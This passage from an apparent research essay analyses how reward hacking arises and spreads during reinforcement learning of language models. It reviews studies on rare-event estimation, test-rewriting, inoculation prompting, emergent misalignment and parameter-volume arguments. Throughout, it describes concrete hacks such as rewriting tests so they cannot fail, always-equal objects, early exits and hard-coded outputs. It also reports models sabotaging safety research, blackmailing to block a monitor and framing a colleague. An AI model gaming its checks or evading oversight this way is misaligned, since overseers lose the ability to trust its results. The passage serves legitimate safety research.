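The first direct figure is based on only two hacks, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, roughly 2 × 10^-5, is thousands of times higher than the weighted estimate. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the true rate rose. At checkpoint 76, the estimate was above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

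The method missed the accidental hacks, which were the majority early in the run. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the hacks had reasoning with no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, that share had fallen to 16.7%.

Suppose a model hacks by accident with probability 3 × 10^-4 and on purpose with probability 3 × 10^-9. If nearly all the sampled openings state an intention to cheat, the estimate of how often it hacks will probably be close to the second number, which is far too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

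Importance weighting can work when the samples cover the likely routes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used it to measure how often models gave harmful answers to a standard set of requests. For most requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. But 10,000 samples are too few to confirm a rate much below one in 10,000, and the reward hacks that are hardest to predict are rarer than that.

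EleutherAI's estimates were more useful as a trend. Their slope over the first few checkpoints separated every type of hack that later exceeded a 10% rate from every type that didn't. However, the test was easy because most of the negative cases came from models that had never trained on hacks. A simpler measure, the log-probability of ready-made example hacks, did no better than chance.

### Conservative training beforehand

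A developer who can't measure a rare hack's rate might try to keep it low by holding the model close to well-understood behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that this can backfire. They trained Qwen3-14B on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers at three values of β, which controls how close the model stays to its original version. They then trained the resulting models with reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, with rewards from three small networks that predict human preferences.

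Their measure of damage divides the learned reward and the real accuracy by their initial values, then adds up the gap between them whenever it is positive. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 from the least to the most conservative setting. Sahoo and colleagues say this is because conservative training makes a model's responses less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to improve honestly and pushes it towards the reward's blind spots.

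This is weak evidence. Each of the three settings has only one total, and three totals would come out in increasing order one time in six even if β had no effect. The gap was negative for most of training, so the totals depend on occasional positive stretches. β also set the strength of a penalty during reinforcement learning, so the runs differed in more than their starting points.

The proposed mechanism isn't well supported either. The three starting models had nearly identical entropy (a measure of how varied their output is), at 0.81 to 0.82. According to the paper's own derivation, entropy should rise with β, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires. A narrower starting policy may still find different loopholes from a broader one, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

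### Hacks that develop during training

A model may start training with one version of a hack and end up using another. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, rewrite the tests for medium and hard LeetCode problems. The models did so in a large fraction of rollouts from the first training step. Most of these attempts failed because the new tests still made real checks that the models' own solutions couldn't pass.

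After about ten steps, the models rewrote tests less often and mainly attempted honest solutions, which rarely worked on such hard problems. From about step 25, they began rewriting tests again, this time with tests that only printed messages and so could never fail, and this behavior became dominant. The same three phases occurred in all five random seeds for both models. A developer who counted test rewrites in the starting models would have found many, but mostly of a kind that received no reward.

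Solving problems honestly could keep a model from returning to hacking. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding honest solutions, while Llama, which solved fewer problems, went back to hacking. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking returned in both models. Starting frequencies were the same throughout, so the difference must have come from the rewards the models earned during training.

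Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for earlier signs of such a change. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with three loopholes open: making an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting the program early, and changing a configuration file for the tests. At each checkpoint they showed the model the same set of solutions, including hacks, and asked it whether each one was correct, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it might pass without being correct. Two other language models graded the answers.

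These abilities emerged in that order. The score for judging correctness crossed Beigi and colleagues' threshold at about step 27, the score for predicting the tests at about step 47, and the score for explaining the exploit at about step 103. Sustained hacking, which they define as a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164.

The abilities appeared before hacking became frequent, but not before the first hacks. In one example from step 40, the model submitted an object that counts as equal to anything and treated this as a proper solution in its reasoning. At that stage, it described 82% of the hacks in the fixed set as correct. By step 200, it described 14% as correct, and for 74% it acknowledged in its reasoning that the output was wrong. This fits EleutherAI's finding that early hacks look accidental and later ones deliberate, although the two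 studies trained their models differently.

Beigi and colleagues also found that the combined score helped predict later hacking. Among checkpoints with a current hack rate below 5%, those with low scores had a hack rate of 5% after another 20 steps, and those with high scores had 37%. Some of this gap could come from differences in the current rate, because a checkpoint that hacks 0.1% of the time and one that hacks 4% of the time both count as below 5%.

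At about step 180, the researchers made several copies of the model and changed the reward. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model moved to the remaining one, which accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks within 60 steps. In another copy, they switched to a complete set of tests that the hacks couldn't pass, and the hack rate dropped from 40% to 3%. After they restored the flawed reward, the rate climbed back to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

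Beigi and colleagues link this quick return to the model's lasting ability to recognise exploits, which the better tests had hardly reduced. The hack rate alone might explain it, though, because honest training had left the rate at 3%, which is already high. By the earlier formula for GRPO with unlimited samples, the rate would reach 25% about 7.5 times as fast from 3% as from 0.09%, which matches the ratio of 164 steps to 22. An original hack rate of around 0.09% would therefore produce the same speed-up without any separate memory of the exploits.

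The set of hacks that training can reach changes as training goes on. The 45% chance of encountering a one-in-100,000 hack applies only if the hack's probability stays constant for all 59,000 rollouts. If learning on other prompts makes the hack ten times as likely halfway through, the chance rises to 96%, and if it makes the hack a tenth as likely, the chance falls to 28%. A model that detects it is in training could also influence which behaviours it samples, and therefore which ones the updates reinforce. A hack count from the base model reliably describes only the first batch, so developers who rely on such counts need to repeat them at later checkpoints.

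## Where volume reasoning still applies

A hack count depends on what the current model samples, while volume reasoning concerns what parameter space contains. Reinforcement learning starts from the base model's weights, so the volumes most likely to matter are those near them. Volume under random initialisation is the wrong measure for reinforcement learning. Scherlis and Belrose estimated a chance of about one in 10^360,000,000 that random initial parameters would closely match Pythia 31M, a trained language model with only 31 million parameters.

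### Random changes to a trained model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured volume in this neighbourhood. They added random noise to every weight of a pretrained model and counted how often the result did better on a task. Their solution density is

δ(m) = Pr[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where s is the score on the task, m is a chosen margin, and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. For the density measurements, σ was 0.005.

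Researchers tested 500 random changes to each of several Qwen2.5 models. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the share of changed models that scored at least as well as the original rose from 0% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 64% for the 32-billion-parameter model. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it rose from 8% to 60%.

These figures use a margin of zero, counting any change that matches or beats the original score, so they overstate how many changes are useful. If larger models are only less sensitive to noise, most changes will barely alter their answers, and about half will meet that standard by luck. But the share of changes that gained at least five percentage points also grew with model size, which lower sensitivity alone doesn't explain.

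Most of the improved models were specialists. Across seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, a change that helped with one task often hurt another, and this pattern was stronger in larger models. A small experiment suggests that varied pretraining is the cause. Gan and Isola trained a network to continue curves such as sine waves, straight lines and square waves, then made random changes to it and tested each changed version on a straight line. Without pretraining, none of 1,000 changes came close to producing the correct line. After pretraining on every type of curve, some changes continued the line well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, and the changes did not improve it.

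### Guessing weights instead of training them

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Draw N random weight changes, typically 5,000.
2. Score each changed model on about 200 training problems.
3. Keep the best K, typically 50.
4. On a new problem, let all K models answer and take the most common answer.

They compared RandOpt with GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older policy gradient method that trains a second network to estimate rewards. All three used the same amount of training compute. The table shows percent accuracy for some of the instruction-tuned models.

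| Model | Task | Original | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Countdown | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 63.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 89.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Programming (MBPP) | 65.9 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 75.1 |
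| OLMo-3-7B | Classifying chemical reactions | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 43.0 |

The comparison favours RandOpt, which gives 50 answers to each problem while PPO and GRPO give one. When Gan and Isola let the other methods vote over 50 answers too, PPO and GRPO both reached about 79% on Countdown with OLMo. Llama learned nothing on Countdown from the policy gradient runs, although it solved about a tenth of the problems before training, so poor settings may explain much of the gap on that model. Part of RandOpt's gain also comes from formatting. For Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, 19.0 points of RandOpt's accuracy came from answers the original model had got right but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 points came from answers it had got wrong.

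The volume argument applies well to RandOpt, which is Guess and Check with a new starting distribution. Each candidate writes its own responses, so one that always edits the test file gets full reward, however rarely the base model edits tests. For a given number of draws, the chance of finding such a candidate depends only on how often a random weight change produces one. If one change in 1,000 does, 5,000 draws will include about five. If one in a million does, the chance of drawing any is 0.5%. GRPO instead depends on how often the current model samples the edit, so the fact that a policy is common among weights near the base model doesn't show that GRPO will find it.

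The experiments don't show how many of the selected models were hacking. In the MBPP tasks, the prompt includes tests that the code should pass, so a model could in principle have hard-coded the expected outputs, but Gan and Isola report only accuracy.

### Random shifts to the output

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès et al., October 2026) reproduced the gains and showed that they don't require changes throughout the network. Adding noise to all of OLMo-3-7B's weights raised its score on Countdown from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to a single component of the first layer block gave at least 85% of that gain.

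They then left the weights unchanged and added random numbers to the logits for the next token. Each candidate had its own fixed set, with one number for every token in the vocabulary, so one candidate might be slightly more likely to write "therefore" in every answer, and another slightly less. Selection and voting worked as before.

On the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark, this raised OLMo's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for weight changes with the same number of candidates. Across four model sizes, logit shifts did better than weight changes in 13 of 15 comparisons on reasoning tasks and were within 0.6 points in the other two. They usually did worse on programming, story ordering and chemistry. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise. In a larger comparison with 5,000 candidates each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 cases,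 and each was significantly better in three.

For strong models, even searching for good weight changes was mostly unnecessary. A vote over 50 answers sampled from the unchanged OLMo model scored 92.1% on Countdown, while the best 50 of 5,000 weight changes scored 91.7%. Selecting weight changes helped more with weaker models, whose answers are too unreliable for a simple vote.

So RandOpt's scores are poor evidence that the neighbourhood of a pretrained model is full of networks with new abilities. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that it still could be. Their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola found the highest densities at 32 billion.

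The noise level also matters. Dufour and colleagues argue that weight noise works mainly by shifting the logits, and that for small changes the shift is roughly linear in the noise. At σ = 0.001, a linear approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in OLMo's preferred next token, compared with 47.2% at 0.004 and only 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at 0.005, so a linear account may miss much of the noise's effect in those measurements.

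The dispute also shows how much a local volume depends on what one draws at random, which is a milder form of Bertrand's paradox. Gaussian noise in the weights and Gaussian noise in the logits are both natural choices around the same base model, but the ratio of two policies' volumes may differ between them.

### Wide and narrow regions

Gröger, Wen and Brbić offer another explanation in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (November 2026). They conclude that the base model already has most of the ability a task requires and that adaptation switches it on. They adapted models to tasks by adding one vector to the internal activations at each layer and keeping it the same for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of added weights.

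If so, a random weight change should succeed when it happens to push the activations in a suitable direction. To test this, they measured how precise the push has to be for nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or copying the input. They took each trained shift in the activations, scaled it up or down, and rotated it away from its trained direction. In the median case, the shift kept at least half its effect at 0.61 to 1.86 times its trained size, and with rotations of up to 50 degrees. The combinations of size and angle that kept at least half the effect form a region, and the region's width is their share of all the combinations tested.

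They then tried 300 random weight changes at each of several noise levels, kept the best 20, and checked on fresh examples whether any still improved the behaviour. The search succeeded in 17% of cases among the quarter of model–behaviour pairs with the widest regions, and in none among the quarter with the narrowest. It also failed in every model for the three behaviours with the narrowest regions.

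This supports the basic idea behind local volume, since random search finds behaviours with more room around them more often. But width on a grid of sizes and angles is very different from volume in weight space. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, only about one random direction in 10^117 lies within 50 degrees of a given one, so the random changes can't have reached these regions through uniform sampling. Weight noise probably pushes activations in some directions much more than others. A change also counted as successful if it improved the behaviour at all, which is easier than keeping half of a trained shift's effect. Because the search was random, the result isn't evidence about whether gradient training is more likely to reach wide regions.

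### The local volume of a hack

Nobody appears to have measured and compared the local volumes of a reward hack and an intended solution. Gan and Isola counted improvements in benchmark scores, and Gröger and colleagues studied harmless behaviours. The local learning coefficients from the mouse-and-cheese game come from successive stages of training rather than from two policies that earn the same reward.

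Scherlis and Belrose's method for estimating volume in parameter space could be adapted here. It starts from a trained network, picks random directions, and finds how far the parameters can move in each before the network's outputs differ from the original by more than a set amount. These distances give an estimate of the volume of the region where the outputs stay within that limit. Volume grows as distance to the power of the number of parameters, so a few unusually long directions account for nearly all of it, and random sampling almost always misses them. The plain estimate is therefore usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Sampling more often from flat directions, along which the outputs change slowly, improves the estimate, but Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close the result is to the truth.

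The timing of the measurement can also reverse a comparison. The region around Scherlis and Belrose's badly generalising image classifier was larger than the region around a normal one for much of training, and became smaller only after about 30,000 steps. They hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming and other hidden behaviour.

A direct test on reward hacks could be simpler. A researcher could apply thousands of random changes to a base model, have each changed model attempt the same problems, and count how many mostly hack and how many mostly solve the problems honestly. The researcher could then train the same base model with GRPO several times and check whether the more common type in the random sample is also the more common result of training.

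That test would need to separate volume from starting frequency, because the two are probably related near the base model. In the prime-counting example, if a behaviour makes up a fraction p of all responses, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is one half. A small random weight change shifts the log-odds by a roughly normally distributed amount centred on zero. Suppose the standard deviation of this shift is 4 for all three rewarded behaviours.

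| Behaviour | Starting probability | Increase in log-odds needed to reach 1/2 | Share of random changes that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions | 0.2 | 1.4 | 36% |
| Hard-coding | 0.01 | 4.6 | 13% |
| Test-editing | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.03% |

Ranking the behaviors by local volume gives the same order as ranking them by sampling probability, but the differences are much smaller. Honest solutions have about 1,300 times the local volume of test-editing, while the base model samples them 200,000 times as often. This order isn't guaranteed, because if the log-odds of test-editing were twice as sensitive to weight changes, its share of the local volume would rise from 0.03% to 4%. Changes this large would also make the linear approximation less reliable, so the exact numbers mean little. A researcher who found that volume predicts the outcome of training would still have to check that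 it predicts better than counting samples.

### What a batch leaves open

Once the model has generated a batch of rollouts and the checker has scored them, the batch is a fixed dataset. For that one update, the data no longer depend on the parameters, and we can calculate the probability a different policy would assign to the same responses. Many policies will agree on everything in the batch and differ elsewhere. Volume or simplicity could help explain which of them the update favours.

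Suppose that every problem in a batch is hard, every test file is writable, and the model has begun to earn its reward by editing the tests. At least two rules fit:

- Edit the test whenever it is writable.
- Edit the test only when the problem is hard.

Both rules produce the same responses to every prompt in this batch, so they earn the same rewards. Suppose the next batch has eight hard and eight easy problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, and the model solves easy problems 90% of the time when it tries.

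| In the next batch | "Whenever it is writable" | "Only when the problem is hard" |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that edit the test | 256 | 128 |
| Honest solutions that earn a reward | 0 | About 115 |
| Groups with mixed rewards | 0 of 16 | 6 or 7 of 16 |

If the model has learned the broader rule, every rollout earns full reward, so GRPO makes no update and the habit stays. If it has learned the narrower rule, most of the easy problems produce updates that reinforce honest work. The two runs now have different training data, even though the rule each model learned had no effect on any reward in the first batch.

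The broader rule looks simpler, because a model that follows it doesn't have to judge how hard a problem is. But the base model's habits may favour the narrower rule. When o4-mini wrote the fine-tuning examples for Countdown-Code, it rewrote the checking code only after failing to find a solution. A commenter on the forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* similarly suggests that arbitrary conditional rules are harder to learn than a general change of personality, but that some personalities are themselves conditional. A model that sees itself as gaming its training might hack hard problems and behave well on easy ones.

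The closest direct evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples sometimes start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a model can also learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but the general solution is "measurably more stable and more efficient". Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict that the misbehaviour would spread. Volume reasoning could help in cases like this, where the dataset is fixed, two solutions fit it, and a measurable property favours one of them.

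But minor features of the data can also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples could undo emergent misalignment almost immediately. This was mostly an effect of response length, and once the lengths matched, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

Supervised training can continue until the network fits the dataset closely, but policy-gradient reinforcement learning usually takes one or a few small steps on each batch and then discards it. Each step moves the current parameters in a direction that makes the rewarded responses more likely, rather than selecting from all the functions that fit the batch. The current parameters therefore largely determine which other behaviours change as well.

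### One hack with several consequences

The best-known example of this comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), an Anthropic paper. The models learned to reward hack in coding environments and then misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. Adding a sentence to the training prompt that described hacking as acceptable largely prevented the other misbehavior, although the models still hacked. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

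In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the result by training an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with GRPO. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a model could pass by hard-coding the expected answers or by exiting the program early. The system prompt described the hacks and, in the inoculated runs, also included the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".

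Their misalignment score runs from 0 to 1 and averages ten measures. Eight come from conversations in which another AI model probes for bad behaviour. In the other two, the model can use blackmail to block a new monitoring system, or falsely accuse a colleague to expand its own role. The table includes a group of models that first trained on about 56,000 invented documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour.

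| Training | Runs | Final hack rate | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 5 | About 100% | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Inoculation prompt | 5 | About 100% | Close to that of models that never learned to hack |
| Invented documents, then ordinary prompt | 4 | About 100% | 0.37 to 0.55 |

All three groups learned to hack almost every time, so nobody could have predicted these differences from the reward or the hack rate. The invented documents seemed to work at first, because the models trained on them spoke well of reward hacking even under hostile questioning. But after reinforcement learning, those models were more misaligned than the ones that had never been trained on the documents.

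In a further test, Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. A model that trained on these documents and then learned to hack gave many more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Learning to hack without the documents had no such effect, and training on the documents alone had little effect. How learning to hack changes a model's other behavior therefore depends partly on what the model already associates with hacking.

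Misalignment also stopped rising once the hack rate reached its maximum. Jose and Stastny attribute this to GRPO having almost stopped updating the model. As in the test-editing example, the model tends to keep whichever version of the habit it has at that point.

### The open replication at the UK AI Security Institute

Golechha and colleagues found much less misalignment in their own replication, and no clear benefit from inoculation. They trained Olmo-7B once with each of six additions to the prompt, which ranged from a request not to hack to a request to hack. The model learned to hack in all six runs, soonest with the request to hack and latest with the request not to. On the two tests that showed the most misalignment, the highest rates came from the inoculated runs.

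These results are weak evidence against inoculation, because there was so little misalignment to prevent. In the main experiments with hints in the prompt, the most misaligned models had overall misalignment rates between 4% and 6.4%. One of the researchers agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide error bars make the inoculation results hard to interpret.

Golechha and colleagues' runs also show how much chance can matter. Two Olmo-7B runs used the same invented documents and environment, and both models learned to hack. On a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, one had a misalignment rate of 65% and the other 39%. The researchers picked the checkpoints by hand, which may account for some of the gap.

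They suggest that because their environment had only three hacks, the simplest solution may have been to memorise each one. With hundreds of different hacks, a general tendency to seek reward might be simpler than a long list, and might bring more misalignment. They haven't tested this. The small number of hacks can't be the whole explanation, because Jose and Stastny's environment had just two and produced much more misalignment in a larger model.

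### Why these results don't show that volume decides

Experiments provide good evidence that the reinforced rollouts leave much of a model's behavior in other contexts undetermined. In an especially clear case, Khalifa and colleagues ended every training prompt with the sentence "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly." Two Qwen models learned to hack in nearly every response, but the hacking almost disappeared when the researchers removed the sentence at test time. "Always hack" and "hack when the prompt contains this sentence" fit the training data equally well, and both models learned something close to the second rule.

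That result is hard to explain with a simple volume argument, because the unconditional rule looks simpler. A defender of the argument could reply that hacking was rare in the starting models, so the conditional rule required a smaller change and may have occupied more parameter volume near them. Without measuring the volumes, one could use the argument to explain either outcome.

Volume alone also cannot explain the effect of inoculation, whether it is measured under random initialisation or near the base model, because Jose and Stastny's ordinary and inoculated runs started from the same weights and used the same reward. The prompts differed, so different functions fit the data in each case. Volume might still favour a harmful function with one prompt and a harmless one with the other, but nobody has measured those volumes.

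Another explanation doesn't involve volume. Reinforcing a hack also strengthens responses whose gradients point in a similar direction. A sentence that calls hacking acceptable changes the gradient for the hack, so reinforcing the same hack may do less to strengthen bad behaviour elsewhere. Researchers could test this directly by measuring the gradients at the start of training.

Part of the effect may not depend on the sentence's meaning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Riché and Warncke attribute some of the benefit of inoculation to having any fixed prompt during training, because the model links what it learns to that prompt. This can't fully explain Jose and Stastny's result, since their ordinary runs also had a fixed prompt.

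### Training on stored rollouts

Some developers sample many responses, store the ones that earn a reward, and fine-tune a model on them. Gan and Isola did something similar to avoid running 50 models for every question. They had RandOpt's best 50 models write 25,000 responses to 500 training problems, selected responses to the harder problems, and fine-tuned the original model on them. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the 76.4% that the 50 models reached together.

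The stored file stays the same whatever the model learns from it, so the volume argument's first premise holds for this stage. Volume may therefore help predict which function the model will learn among those that fit the file. However, the relevant volume is still only that near the starting weights, and training could favour some functions for reasons other than volume.

The premise doesn't hold for the process that produced the file. If a developer takes 100,000 rollouts of the prime-counting task from the base model and keeps the successes, the file will contain about 20,000 honest solutions and 1,000 hard-coded ones, with a 10% chance of at least one test edit. A model that fits the file closely will hard-code about 4.8% of the time, whereas the exact policy gradient reduced hard-coding to 0.27%. If a test edit gets into the file, the model trains on it in every pass, however rarely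 the model would have written one itself.

Many developers repeat the procedure, using the newly trained model to write the next file. Suppose the first file contains test edits only on hard problems. A model trained on it could learn to edit tests only on hard problems, or on easy ones too. If it learns the broader rule, the next file will contain many test edits on easy problems, and a developer who keeps every rewarded response will train the next model on them.
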